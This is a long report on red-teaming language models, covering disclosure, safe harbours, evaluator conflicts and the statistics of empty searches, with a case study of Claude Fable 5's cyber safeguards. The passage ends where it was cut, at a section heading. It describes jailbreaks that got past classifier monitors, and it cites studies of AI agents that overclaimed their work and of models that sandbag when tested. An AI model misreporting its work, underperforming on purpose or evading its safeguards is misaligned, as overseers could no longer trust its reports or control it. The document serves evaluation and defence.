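Outsiders can report a weakness through a bounty platform, which gives them written rules and a place to send it, but a bounty covers only the weaknesses the developer has agreed to pay for. Reports sent directly to the company can cover anything, though this works best for people who know someone there. In *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*, Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues (2024) reported a strong impression among researchers that knowing OpenAI employees made it easier to get into the company's access programmes. They also found that the chance of getting any reply to a report varied dramatically between companies. Their evidence came from informal discussions among themselves and colleagues, and they acknowledged that it left out people whom the risks had already deterred.

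A government institute can get a faster response than most individuals, as CAISI did with the vulnerabilities it found in ChatGPT agent. Large companies can get attention too, as Amazon did in June 2026 with its report on Claude Fable 5.

Publishing a finding warns users and other developers and puts public pressure on the company, but it also informs attackers. Researchers who find ordinary security flaws usually keep the details private for an agreed period, often 90 days, while the company works on a fix. AI testers had no settled custom when Longpre and colleagues wrote. Many weren't sure whether to warn the company first or whether to publish their prompts, and some told only close contacts.

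In 2025 Longpre and several co-authors proposed shared disclosure of flaws. The case for it is strong because a jailbreak that works on one company's model often works on others. A tester who reports it to only one developer may leave the rest exposed, and few people will track down the right contact at five companies. A common form and an organisation that forwards reports would remove most of that work. But that organisation would hold a list of unfixed jailbreaks, making it a tempting target for thieves.

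### Legal risk and safe harbours

Uninvited testers also take a legal risk. The big developers' terms of service forbid much of what red-teamers do, including jailbreaking, and let the company close accounts or sue. Longpre and colleagues knew of public-interest researchers who had lost accounts at OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney. Midjourney, which makes an image generator, repeatedly suspended an artist without warning or explanation while the artist was investigating whether its product plagiarised other people's work. Such suspensions can cost a tester hundreds of dollars.

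Two American laws add to the worry. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act lets companies sue over unauthorised access to a computer, and the Digital Millennium Copyright Act lets them sue people who get around technical protections. Longpre and colleagues acknowledged that applying the first law to attacks on AI models is complicated. They also noted that when the New York Times sued OpenAI, the company tried to get the case dismissed by alleging that the newspaper's research into its model was hacking.

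These risks affect which models outsiders test. Much independent research used Meta's Llama models, which people can download and run on their own machines, so they can't lose an account for testing them. Much of the rest used OpenAI's models, partly because the company often enforced its rules loosely. Other developers' models received less outside scrutiny, whether or not they were safer.

The US Justice Department announced in 2022 that it would no longer seek criminal charges over good-faith security research, according to CyberScoop's *HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support 'good faith' AI research*. That policy doesn't stop a company from suing. It also may not protect someone who tests a chatbot for racism, because racism isn't a security flaw in the usual sense.

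Longpre and colleagues therefore asked developers to make two promises. Under a legal safe harbour, a company would treat good-faith testing that follows its disclosure rules as authorised and would not sue the testers. The company could not be the sole judge of good faith, a power that Meta and Anthropic reserved at the time. Under a technical safe harbour, it would try not to suspend these testers' accounts and would restore any that it had suspended unfairly. In return, testers would report problems promptly, keep them private for the agreed period, and avoid harming users or looking at private data.

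Criminals could pose as researchers. The legal promise would do little for them, because it protects only people who can later show that they followed the rules. The technical promise is harder to keep, since a company's monitoring system may receive the same requests from a tester and a criminal. Longpre and colleagues suggest that universities or non-profits vet testers in advance and take responsibility for any misuse of the access they grant. The University of Michigan has already acted as an intermediary for researchers studying Meta's social media data. Such vetting should work for academics but would do little for hobbyists without an institution. Neither promise would protect testers from criminal law, which in some places forbids generating certain images for any purpose.

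Developers have adopted only part of this. None of the seven whose policies Longpre and colleagues examined offered comprehensive protection, according to Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research*. After reading an early draft of their paper, OpenAI extended its existing safe harbour to academic research on model safety, though the scope remained unclear. In January 2026 HackerOne, a company that connects businesses with security researchers, introduced a standard safe harbour for good-faith AI testing, building on its 2022 version for ordinary software (HackerOne, 2026). Adoption is voluntary, so it helps only people who test the systems of companies that adopt it.

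### Who pays, who publishes and who can redact

Invited assessors face less legal risk, but the developer has more control over their work. SecureBio agreed with OpenAI on five business days to evaluate Astra before release, but got only four and had to narrow its assessment. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* reports this, citing a disclosure that SecureBio made under AEF-1, a voluntary standard for evaluators' working conditions. According to the standard, an independent evaluation often needs at least 20 business days.

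Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who leads the AI Futures Project, told NPR that the companies "have all the bargaining power" and can almost dictate terms. If an assessor turns down a bad offer, it loses access to the model and the developer can still launch on time. He wants laws that require outside evaluations and specify how extensive they must be. NPR reported that no such laws existed.

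A developer can influence an assessor without paying it. METR doesn't take payment from AI companies, but it gets access to unreleased models and free use of their products, which it acknowledges gives it a reason to keep relations cordial. It also shares a building with some AI company staff, and some people on the evaluation in question had close personal relationships with such staff. Accenture's position looks worse. In September 2026 Anthropic named the consultancy as an embedded evaluator, although another part of Anthropic was already working with Accenture to promote Anthropic's AI tools to businesses. Accenture therefore has a commercial interest in the success of products it is supposed to assess for safety. Neither company addressed this in its press release.

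Personal ties are hard to avoid in a field of a few dozen organisations, where most people with the right skills have worked with one another. Disclosing them, as METR does, is a reasonable second best. Commercial ties are easier to avoid, because a developer can hire an evaluator that doesn't also sell its products.

Publication rights vary just as much. Some evaluators publish full reports on their own websites, while the work of others appears publicly only as a short passage in a system card. CNA reported that after a 2026 pilot review of OpenAI's internal monitoring, the company received the full 61-page report and the public got only a broad summary, which OpenAI could redact. Developers need to remove details that would help attackers, but a fair contract would let the assessor say publicly that the developer removed material and whether the omission affects the conclusions.

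Gray Swan tries to solve the problem by separating its private evaluations, which AI companies commission, from its public ones, which it pays for itself and keeps full editorial control over. The public ones include the Frontier Hazard Tracker. Gray Swan (2026) also says it has published a conflict-of-interest policy and lets anyone reuse the results with attribution. This is a clear improvement on a report that the developer both paid for and edited. But Gray Swan still earns money from some of the firms it ranks, and it developed 12 of the tracker's 17 benchmarks with Nvidia, which sells chips to AI developers. Publishing the underlying results is probably a better safeguard than separating the two kinds of work, because outsiders can check the results.

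### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and SpaceX signed a voluntary accord that covers many of these questions. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* describes its four layers. Companies should have internal controls to monitor what their models can do and whether they behave as intended. An internal team should check that the controls work, and an independent external auditor or evaluator should also assess them. An independent board committee should receive reports from all three layers and make sure the company fixes any problems.

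The board committee could matter more to red-teamers than the auditor. Under the process OpenAI described for Astra, an advisory group made recommendations and the leadership made the decisions. A committee that hears directly from an outside assessor would give findings a second route to people who can overrule a decision to launch.

The accord has no legal force, though Trump called it "morally binding". It sets no penalties, and NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control'* (2026) points out that it doesn't settle who chooses the auditors or what standards they apply. Still, it marks a change of attitude, since Trump's former AI adviser David Sacks had dismissed outside assessments as "pseudoscience", as Eastland recalls in *Trump backs independent AI audits in shift toward stronger safety measures*. The signatories left open whether the commitments might later become law.

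On 3 December the companies and the administration agreed on dates. By 31 December the companies are to form the internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. By 31 January 2027 they are to have minimum internal standards for those controls, and they will "aim" to have held a board committee meeting. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, notes that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

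The order of these dates is awkward because companies have to hire an auditor a month before they need to have the standards the auditor will presumably check. An auditor hired early could help improve the standards, but would then be assessing rules it had helped write. A company could also meet every deadline and release its next model before the auditor had reported anything.

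## What it means when a red team finds nothing

When a red team finds nothing, either the model had no significant flaws or the team missed them. Developers tend to report both outcomes in the same words, so readers have to judge which occurred from how the testers searched.

No amount of testing can show that a model has no flaws. *Security practices in AI development* (2025) explains why by comparing models with ordinary software. A program has far more possible paths than anyone could test, so testers have to use the paths they tried to predict how it will behave on the rest. The problem is worse for a language model because it accepts any text. But a search that finds nothing can still be evidence that any remaining flaws are not easy to find.

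### What an empty search rules out

If testers find serious flaws at a constant average rate of *r* per hour, the chance that they find none in *T* hours is e^(−*rT*). At one flaw per 100 hours, the chance of finding none in 1,000 hours is about 1 in 22,000, so finding none is strong evidence against a rate that high. At one flaw per 2,000 hours, the chance of finding none in the same time is 61%, so that result would be unsurprising.

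Statisticians usually rule out rates that would give an empty result less than 5% of the time. The chance of an empty result, e^(−*rT*), falls to 5% when *rT* is about 3, so finding nothing in *T* hours rules out, at 95% confidence, only rates above about 3/*T*. Finding nothing in 1,000 hours, the figure quoted for Claude Fable 5's testing in June 2026, would still be consistent with a rate as high as one flaw per 333 hours.

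The highest rate consistent with this result is about 3 flaws per 1,000 hours. At that rate, an attacker who matched the testers' skill and worked for 500 hours, about three months full-time, would have a 78% chance (1 − e^(−1.5)) of finding a flaw. The true rate may be much lower. To bring that worst-case chance down to 5%, the red team would need to search for about 29,000 hours without finding a flaw, which is roughly a year's work for 15 people.

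The same arithmetic applies to fixed sets of prompts. Kaur calculates that if a model gives no harmful answers to 520 prompts, its true failure rate on such prompts is below 0.57%, or about one in 174, at 95% confidence. This is good evidence against common failures, because a model that failed 1% of the time would pass only about once in 200 tests. But a model that failed once in 1,000 prompts would pass 59% of the time. A developer can therefore learn a lot from a clean result on common failures such as insults, but very little from one on rare catastrophic answers.

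These limits assume that the prompts are independent, but test sets often contain families of similar prompts, and a model that refuses one will probably refuse the others. With families of 25 and a modest correlation of 0.1 within each, Kaur's correction reduces 520 prompts to the equivalent of about 150, which raises the limit from one in 174 to roughly one in 50.

*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) tried to predict rare failures from small samples. It used 900 samples to forecast the risk at 90,000 samples, and 86% of its misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Such forecasts could help a developer decide where to test next, but with a tenfold error, a flaw expected to take two months of full-time work to find could take 20 months.

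The meaning of an empty search also depends on how likely a flaw was beforehand. Davies reported in 2025 that the UK institute's team had broken every system it tested. Suppose a reader is 95% sure that a new model has a universal jailbreak, and that a red team has a 50% chance of finding it if it exists. After an empty search, the reader should still be about 90% sure, since 0.95 × 0.5 / (0.95 × 0.5 + 0.05) = 0.90. If the team has a 95% chance of finding it, the figure drops to 49%. How reassuring an empty search should be therefore depends mostly on how good the team is at finding flaws that exist.

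### Why hours are not interchangeable

The formula treats all hours alike, so 500 people testing for two hours each count the same as ten people testing for 100 hours each. But if one person has to build on partial successes for 40 hours before they can find a flaw, none of the 500 can find it. The ten would each have 60 hours left after that, or 600 in total. If each finds the flaw at an average rate of once per 200 hours in that time, there is a 95% chance that at least one of them succeeds.

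An attacker with 500 hours would have 460 left after the first 40, and a 90% chance of success. The crowd's 1,000 hours without a finding would not have revealed this risk, because they put an upper limit only on how often other two-hour visitors would succeed. A limit calculated on the fifth day of Anthropic's public challenge could have been misleading in the same way, since all four entrants who cleared every level did so in the last two days.

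Kaur therefore counts a whole campaign as one trial when each attempt builds on the last, as when an expert sends 100 prompts and adjusts each one to the model's previous answer. The trial's value as evidence depends on how much more likely the campaign is to succeed against an unsafe model than against an acceptable one. If it would break 90% of unsafe models and 10% of acceptable ones, a failed campaign divides the odds that the model is unsafe by nine. Kaur estimates that a fixed test would need about 4,400 prompts to provide as much evidence about failures that occur once in 1,000 prompts. But if the campaign would also break 85% of acceptable models, its failure cuts the odds by only a third.

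The formula also assumes that attackers are no better than the testers. *Capability-Based Scaling Trends* (2025) tested more than 600 pairings of AI attackers and target models and found that the gap in general ability between the two predicted how often attacks succeeded. It forecasts that an attacker of fixed ability, such as a human, will become less effective as models improve. A team that found five flaws last year and none this year may have fallen behind the model, while an attacker with a stronger AI helper might still find flaws.

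### How weak programmes mislead

A weak programme can produce an empty result without anybody lying. The simplest way is to choose an easy scope. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Application* compares a red team that uses only easy attacks to a mathematics exam made up entirely of arithmetic, which can't measure ability at anything harder. Instructions can also narrow the search by directing testers to the harms a model resists best.

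Time limits also narrow what a red team tests. Feffer and colleagues found that crowds with 30 to 50 minutes per task mostly stayed in areas where attacks were easy, so harder areas may have gone untested. Unless the report lists the untested areas, readers may assume the model passed in them.

A fixed list of attacks has a similar weakness. *CART* (2026) describes an automated system that chooses its next attacks based on what it has already found. On every target where the two were compared, it found a higher failure rate than the fixed prompts did.

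The wrong testers can miss a flaw that is in front of them, as when a chemist gives up at the first refusal.

Testing a substitute model adds a different error, because the flaws may not carry over. *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (2026) casts doubt even on close substitutes. Twelve models it audited were about equally vulnerable on average, with scores between 0.46 and 0.51 before correction for the judge's errors, but similar averages don't show that the same attacks work on each model. An earlier version of the same model is also a substitute. If a team spent 1,000 hours testing but the developer changed the safeguards after 700, only the last 300 hours apply directly to the final version, and the limit rises from one flaw per 333 hours to one per 100.

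A short testing window reduces the hours available and rules out slow attacks. Four people working for one week have about 160 hours. If the model has flaws that such testers find once every 333 hours on average, the team has a 62% chance of finding none. Charnock and colleagues argue that limited access and information also make evaluators miss dangers, so a team short of time, access and information is likely to report nothing, whatever the model is like.

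Developers also decide what counts as a finding. AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* criticizes them for grading severity by opaque and inconsistent rules, so that one company might treat as minor what another considers its most serious finding. The four outside firms that tested GPT-6 Astra found nothing that met OpenAI's severity criteria. Someone who read only their result would not know that OpenAI's own search had found jailbreaks.

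An empty result is impossible to interpret if nobody recorded the effort behind it. If a developer invites 400 people and reports that none succeeded, those people may have spent 5,000 hours trying or 50. Feffer and colleagues found that developers usually disclosed the cost of crowd workers but not of experts, and did not give a complete figure for any of the six exercises studied.

Caveats tend to disappear when a red team's results are summarized. A testers' report might read, "In five days with an early version, in English only, we found no universal jailbreak." A system card could shorten this to "External experts found no universal jailbreak", and an announcement could mention only "extensive external red-teaming". Each statement is true, but somebody who reads only the announcement can't tell that the testers had five days and never tried the released version. Developers could prevent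 much of this by letting testers approve every sentence that refers to their work.

The model may behave differently in tests than in use, which would add to these problems. Some models can recognise a test and deliberately underperform. Kaur points out that a method proven on a cooperative model will then look more reliable than it is, and that repeating it may add little, because all the answers could follow from the model's one decision to hide its ability. A model may also have been trained, by accident or sabotage, to misbehave only when it sees a particular trigger, which testers are unlikely to hit by chance. Access to a model's reasoning and internal workings helps with this problem, but more ordinary prompting may not.

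### Comparing two teams

A developer can estimate how many flaws its testers missed by having two teams search the same model separately. Suppose one team finds 20 flaws, the other finds 15, and five are on both lists. The second team found a quarter of the first team's flaws. If its 15 flaws are also a quarter of all the flaws, the total is 60. In general, the estimated total is the product of the two counts divided by the overlap, here 20 × 15 / 5. The teams found 30 different flaws, so about 30 remain.

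Biologists use this method to estimate animal populations, by marking the animals they catch and seeing how many marked ones turn up in a second catch. Software engineers have applied it to inspections since 1992, according to *Capture-recapture in software inspections after 10 years research*. The estimate is rough when the overlap is small. It would be 100 with three shared flaws and about 38 with eight.

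The estimate also tends to be too low, because some flaws are easier to find than others. A model might have 20 easy flaws, each of which a team has a 50% chance of finding, and 100 hard ones, each with a 10% chance. Two teams would each find about 20 flaws, with about six in common. The formula would then give an estimate of 67 flaws, although the model has 120.

Briand, El Emam and colleagues tested several versions of the method in *Quantitative Evaluation of Capture-Recapture Models to Control Software Inspections* (1997). They used inspections by software professionals at NASA of requirements documents whose defects were already known. The estimates tended to be too low, and no version was accurate enough with fewer than four inspectors. The researchers recommended a version that allows for some defects being harder to find than others. A developer with only two teams should therefore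 treat the estimate as a rough minimum.

Shared instructions make the underestimate worse, because teams that read the same list of suspected weaknesses will find more of the same flaws. If the two teams in the first example had found ten flaws in common instead of five, they would have found 25 between them and the formula would give a total of 30, so the developer would conclude that only five were left. Flaws outside the instructions would not appear on either team's list or affect the estimate. Dividing the work between the teams reduces the overlap and makes the estimate too high. The developer should give both teams the same broad scope, keep their findings separate, and avoid suggesting where to look.

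Automated attackers may be especially likely to miss the same flaws as each other. *PROBE* (2026) compared the software bugs that AI coding agents found with the ones that human maintainers had fixed. For the typical type of bug, a run of GPT-5.6 Luna overlapped about six times as much with other runs of the same agent as with the human list. Switching models didn't solve the problem, since other models found 87% of the listed bugs that all nine Luna runs had found, but only 5% of those that every run had missed. Jailbreaks may differ from bugs in code, but a developer that compared two AI attackers could easily conclude from their similar findings that few flaws remained, when both had missed the same ones.

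Nobody seems to have published a two-team estimate for a red team's findings on a language model. The closest use of such statistics is probably *Measuring Brand and Source Discovery under Repeated LLM Queries* (2026), which estimates how many company names or websites a model would mention if someone kept asking. Names are easy to count, but people may disagree about whether two jailbreak reports describe the same flaw, which changes the overlap between the teams' findings. Developers also fix flaws while testing continues, so the second team may face a different model. Both problems seem manageable if the developer has both teams test the same frozen version and has somebody outside the teams match their reports.

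The formula gives no answer, though, if both teams find nothing. For that case, the developer needs flaws that it already knows about.

### Testing the testers with planted flaws

Harlan Mills, a software engineer, proposed planting artificial defects in a program before testing it. If a tester finds 12 of 20 planted defects and nine real ones, she seems to find about 60% of what is there, so the program probably had about 15 real defects, of which six remain. If she finds 12 planted defects and no real ones, that is some evidence that the program has few or no real defects. Finding no real defects is very weak evidence of this if she also finds only two of the 20 planted ones.

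The main objection to testing a red team with planted defects is that they are much easier to find than natural ones, a point Briand and colleagues attribute to John Musa. A red team could pass the test and still miss the flaws that matter. A developer can partly reduce this problem by using real flaws. It can give testers a private copy of the model in which it has reopened a weakness that took an earlier team weeks to find, or switched off one defence for a narrow subject. Someone outside the exercise should keep the list of these flaws.

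Planting a few flaws gives only a rough measure of how many a red team would find. If a team finds all five planted flaws, the developer can be 95% confident only that it would find at least 55% of similar flaws, because a team with a 55% chance of finding each one would find all five about 5% of the time. If it finds all ten out of ten, the figure is 74%. To show a rate of at least 95% with the same confidence, the developer would have to plant 59 flaws and the team would have to find every one. But even five would expose a very weak team, and developers already have plenty of old jailbreaks to choose from.

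Kaur proposes running the same test on a model known to have the dangerous ability. Developers often have such a model, since a helpful-only version may be suitable, but Kaur found that almost none report how often their test detects the ability in it.

Planting flaws can also keep testers alert. Software in SAGE, an American air-defence system, showed radar operators simulated aircraft because people who watch a screen for rare events stop paying attention. Red-teamers who know that the model contains planted flaws, but not where or how many, have a reason to keep looking after a week of finding nothing.

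Planting known defects is just as useful for checking AI testers, whose reports can be misleading. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026) hid defects in the material that agents had to review and compared the agents' reports with logs of what they had done. One agent flagged two of four planted defects in payment software. It wrote that it had "enumerated and compiled all 221 modules" without mentioning that it had never opened 85 of them. In a planning task, Gemini 3.1 Pro opened 24 of 519 files, flagged none of the three planted problems, and reported that it had evaluated 210 items. Without the logs and the planted defects, a reader could have concluded from either report that the search was thorough.

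Testers may also stop after a few successes. *Beyond Single Bugs* (2025) gave language models files of code with known vulnerabilities. When a file had nine, the models typically found three or four. On C code, one model found 91% of the vulnerabilities when each file had one, but 44% when each had five. Newer models are probably better at this, but a developer should still plant several flaws together as well as one at a time.

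### The charge of "security theater"

In 2024 Feffer and colleagues argued that using red-teaming as a catch-all answer to regulators' concerns "verges on security theater", meaning a precaution that makes people feel safer without making them much safer. All six exercises they studied had found risky behaviour, and none had resulted in a decision not to release the model. Examples of what the testers found were public for only half of the exercises. Details of the fixes were often missing too, which made it hard to tell whether they had worked. The researchers worried that red-teaming could turn into a stamp of approval. They also suspected that conflicts of interest might keep in-house teams from ever recommending that a release be blocked, and that outside teams would lack the power to block one.

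Majumdar and colleagues make a similar complaint, calling red-teaming "performative" when a company has no clear process for turning findings into improvements.

None of the six exercises led to a decision against release, but this is weak evidence that they were ineffective. A developer that finds a flaw and fixes it may have no reason to withhold the model, and six early cases are too few to show that findings never delay a release. The missing information about fixes is a better reason for doubt, because without it nobody outside the company can tell whether an exercise was effective or only a formality.

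Defenders reply that red-teaming was never supposed to measure safety. NVIDIA tells developers that red-teaming is for exploration, and that a single failure is enough to show that failure is possible. An incomplete search can still find real problems. Feffer and colleagues accept this, and note that in every exercise they studied, red-teamers found harmful behaviour that more systematic methods seemed to have missed. *To Err is AI* (2024) reports that after 495 hackers took part in GRT 2, the 2024 DEF CON event, the judges changed the tested model's documentation and paid people who had shown that the changes were needed.

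Finding and fixing flaws helps most if attackers would otherwise have found the same ones. The evidence from ordinary software is mixed. *SoK* (2026) cites an estimate that, each year, other people rediscover only about 5.7% of the vulnerabilities that someone has found and kept secret, which suggests that a fix seldom removes a flaw an attacker is about to use. It also cites one study that found no clear sign that mature software was running out of vulnerabilities, and another that found a decline in vulnerabilities in the OpenBSD operating system after years of audits. Testers and attackers may find the same jailbreaks more often than they find the same software vulnerabilities, since people share jailbreaks widely and many jailbreaks work on several models. If so, fixing the known ones should stop a lot of casual misuse, though it would do less against a patient attacker with a new method.

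The defence is convincing for a programme that publishes and fixes what it finds. It doesn't justify a developer presenting a search that found nothing as reassurance, because a search that can find some flaws may still be far too weak to show that there are no others. Feffer and colleagues are right about that use of red-teaming unless the developer gives readers enough detail to judge the search.

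### What a report should disclose

Feffer and colleagues ask every report to include the resources used, whether the exercise met goals set beforehand, what the developer did about the findings, and what other tests it ran. Kaur proposes a form with 22 entries for each category of harm, and a developer could complete most of the entries from its existing records. In nine public documents about leading models, Kaur found only one result reported with the exact numbers of both harmful outputs and tests.

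Even exact numbers can mislead if the report is vague about what they count. Anthropic's report on Claude 2 recorded failures on four of 328 prompts, or about 1.2%. The testers sampled five answers to each prompt, but the report didn't give the number of harmful answers. Readers therefore can't work out the failure rate per answer, which matters more to users.

For an empty result, these are the most important items.

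| What to disclose | Why it matters |
|---|---|
| Model version, and which safeguards were on | Testing of an earlier version is weaker evidence about the released one |
| Scope, including what nobody tested | Readers may take an untested area for a safe one |
| Testers' skills, access and instructions | The result applies only to attackers who are no better placed |
| Hours per person, and how many people were active | 1,000 hours could be ten experts or 500 visitors |
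| What counted as a finding, and who decided | A high threshold can turn several weak findings into none |
| Partial successes | An attack that nearly worked may succeed with more time |
| Planted flaws, and how many the team found | These show whether the team could find flaws at all |
| Who could edit the report, and what they removed | Missing caveats may change the conclusion |

A useful summary can still be short. It might read: "Eight attack specialists and four biologists each spent 80 hours testing the release version, in English and Mandarin. No attack got the model to answer more than three of our ten test questions. The team found seven of ten planted flaws and did not test images." A reader could work out that 960 hours without a finding rule out only rates above about one flaw per 320 hours for similar testers, and that this team may miss about three flaws in ten.

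Developers who worry that disclosure would help attackers have good reason to withhold the prompts behind a partial success. But an attacker gains very little from knowing how many hours the testers worked or how many planted flaws they found. Publishing those figures is more likely to embarrass the developer, if they show that the search was short.

Kaur also wants developers to register their targets and decision rules before testing. The registration should include the planned number of hours. Otherwise a developer can stop early while the count of findings is still zero, or keep testing after a finding until it can announce enough hours without another one.

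## The Fable 5 case, June 2026

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026 and reported in its system card that red-teamers had found no universal jailbreak of the model's safeguards against cyberattacks. On 12 June the US government restricted access to the model because researchers at Amazon had got past some of those safeguards. Anthropic switched it off for all customers until 1 July.

The safeguards mattered more than usual because Fable 5 is the same underlying model as Mythos 5, which Anthropic considered too good at hacking for general release. A probe, a small detector that reads the model's internal activity, screened all of Fable 5's traffic. It passed anything suspicious to a second AI model, which combined the probe's result with its own to decide whether to block the conversation. The weaker Claude Opus 4.8 answered blocked requests. Anthropic later wrote that it had doubled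 the staff working on these defences in the month before launch.

Anthropic expected the classifiers to withstand several days of continuous attack by top experts, but not to be perfect. Readers can judge the results by that standard.

### What the testers found

Most of the testing in the card used realistic attack tasks that Anthropic wrote, such as developing ransomware, exploiting a software flaw or compromising a target system. Anthropic kept the tasks easy enough that Opus 4.6 and 4.7 could usually complete them, so a failure would point to the safeguards rather than a lack of skill in the model.

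| Tester | What they attacked | Effort | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public bounty | Opus 4.8 with similar safeguards | About 100,000 attempts, roughly 1,000 hours | Two task-specific jailbreaks |
| Private bounty | Fable 5 | 2,000 submissions | Nothing |
| UK AISI | Fable 5's launch safeguards | A few hours, then about two days | Answers to single questions, then some multi-step work |
| Trajectory Labs | Mostly Opus 4.8 with similar safeguards | Five days adapting one attack, about five more on another method | One browser exploit and several simpler tasks |
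| 10a Labs | Mostly Opus 4.8 with similar safeguards | About 20 hours | Nothing |
| ALICE | Opus 4.8 with similar safeguards | Not given | No task completed, but uneven blocking of borderline requests |
| Unnamed partner | Fable 5's launch safeguards | 30 public jailbreaks | No harmful single request answered |
| Anthropic's automated attacker | Fable 5 | Up to 400 turns per run | 5% of tasks completed |

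Gray Swan hosted both bounties. Participants could use other AI models as long as the target model did the key intellectual work. Both successes in the public bounty were on simpler tasks that also had legitimate uses, and each needed an approach specific to that question. Nobody succeeded in the private bounty. Anthropic continued it as hourly-paid work because it was difficult and Anthropic wanted to keep people engaged.

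The number of attempts makes the public bounty look more thorough than it was. Participants made 100,000 attempts in 1,000 hours, an average of 36 seconds each, which is very short for tasks that could involve long interactions. Many attempts probably ended in a quick block. If the private participants worked at the same pace, their 2,000 submissions took 20 hours, which would rule out only flaws that such testers find more often than about once in seven hours. They may well have taken more care, but even if each submission took ten times as long, they would have spent only 200 hours on the real model.

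UK AISI got much further. Within a few hours its testers had a jailbreak that drew answers to single questions about offensive hacking, such as how to find and exploit vulnerabilities. About two days later they had extended it to tasks in which the model acts as an agent, and the model sometimes carried out several malicious steps in a row. They couldn't reliably get it to complete a long task, and they were still modifying the attack when Anthropic released the model. The institute called these interim results from a compressed testing window. It had also needed to adapt its methods to long agent tasks, so it warned against using these times to compare Fable 5 with other models.

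Trajectory Labs, a testing company, had the most complete success. Its testers got Opus 4.8, running behind Fable-style safeguards, to exploit a vulnerability in the Firefox browser. They had developed the attack against an earlier version of the safeguards and needed five days to adapt it to the launch version. That roughly matches Anthropic's standard of several days, although it excludes the time spent developing the original attack. The testers' other jailbreaks worked only on single, simpler tasks.

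The clean results from 10a Labs and the unnamed partner are weaker evidence than UK AISI's. 10a Labs spent its 20 hours on a single ransomware task using established techniques. The partner found that Fable 5 answered none of its harmful requests, with or without the 30 public jailbreaks. UK AISI got answers to similar requests within a few hours because its testers could invent new techniques, so the partner's result alone would have made readers far too confident in the model's safeguards.

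Anthropic's automated attacker was a helpful-only version of Opus 4.7 that could go back to an earlier point whenever the safeguards blocked it. It completed 73% of the tasks on Opus 4.7 and 57% on Opus 4.8, each with its default safeguards, compared with 5% on Fable 5. Because the attacker and the tasks were the same, this is good evidence that the new safeguards were much stronger. SC Media reported that Anthropic said the tasks were mostly simple and unrepresentative of real use, and that it had seen no successful jailbreak of its production system on more complex ones.

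Longer attacks may well be harder to hide. 10a Labs noticed that the classifiers reacted to the overall pattern once enough pieces of an attack had appeared. On the ExploitBench hacking benchmark, with no jailbreak attempted, Fable 5's safeguards flagged 407 of 410 runs, but on average only after 27 turns. An attacker who needs something small could therefore get it before the classifiers react, so testing only complete attacks would miss part of the risk.

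### Limits that Anthropic disclosed

Anthropic itself listed several weaknesses of the bounties. Participants had no programming interface, so they couldn't run highly automated attacks. They also couldn't rewind a conversation after a block. Strict vetting and a short run limited the number of attempts on Fable 5 itself, and the public bounty used a substitute whose probe Anthropic had trained on a different model.

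Other tests made up for some of this. For example, the automated attacker could rewind, and UK AISI combined manual and automated methods. The use of a substitute is harder to excuse, because nearly all of the bounty hours and most of the work by outside firms were spent on it. Anthropic had an understandable reason to use one, since a public contest on an unreleased model would have meant releasing it. But apart from the small private bounty, this left UK AISI's short test as the only reported work by outside specialists devising new attacks on the final safeguards.

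Anthropic didn't list another limit that turned out to matter. The test tasks were attacks, and testers succeeded by completing them, so few had reason to explore work on the border between attack and defence, such as searching code for flaws. ALICE, another outside firm, noticed that the safeguards blocked borderline requests inconsistently, but that finding took up half a sentence.

### From the card to the announcement

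Most people will have read Anthropic's launch announcement, *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), and not the system card. According to the announcement, the bounty "produced no universal jailbreaks in over 1,000 hours of testing", but the system card gave the effort as "on the order of 1,000 hours", which could mean 700. The announcement also left out that this testing was on Opus 4.8, that the bounty had produced two task-specific jailbreaks, and that Trajectory Labs had got a working browser exploit.

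Anthropic wrote in its launch post that outside organisations had so far found no universal jailbreak on long agent tasks, although UK AISI had made progress towards one in a brief initial window. That is accurate, and Anthropic deserves credit for including it in the post, which also linked to the card.

Three days later, Anthropic used a shorter version in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), which defended the model against the government's order. The statement describes thousands of hours of red-teaming by the US government, UK AISI, private organisations and Anthropic's own staff, and says that no testers had yet found a universal jailbreak. It left out the qualification about long agent tasks and did not mention UK AISI's progress. The statement was true, because UK AISI's attack fell short of a universal jailbreak, but it gave readers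 no indication that testers had drawn out answers about hacking within hours.

### The first three days

Shortly after launch, a well-known jailbreaker who uses the name Pliny the Liberator made the first public claim to have jailbroken Fable 5. Pliny posted screenshots of answers on hacking, chemistry and explosives, along with what was supposedly the model's system prompt. SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak* reports Anthropic's reply that some of the answers hadn't come from Fable 5 and that the rest contained general information from public sources. The company also argued that getting past the model's own refusals doesn't disable the separate classifiers that guard against the worst misuse. It reviewed recent usage and found no sign that anyone had obtained truly dangerous material.

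The distinction between refusals and classifiers is sound, and the system prompt was irrelevant because Anthropic publishes its system prompts. But Anthropic was judging a complaint about its own product. Pliny's claim also lacked most of what makes a finding useful, including proof of which model had produced each answer. Fable 5 passed blocked requests to Opus 4.8, so it was easy to mistake an Opus 4.8 answer for one from Fable 5.

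Amazon's finding had a much bigger effect. According to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable*, Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic that also sells access to its models, called administration officials on the evening of Thursday 11 June to share a report on a jailbreak its researchers had found. At least five other companies called senior officials that evening or the next morning. Officials then spent hours on Friday trying and failing to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model.

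A source at Anthropic told Axios that the government called at 1 p.m. and gave the company 90 minutes to take down Fable 5 and Mythos 5, citing a national security threat that it wouldn't describe. The formal order arrived at 5:21 p.m. and barred all foreign nationals from using either model, wherever they were, including Anthropic's own foreign staff. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time, so it shut both models down for everyone. Fable 5 was unavailable by about 10 p.m.

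### What Amazon's researchers had shown

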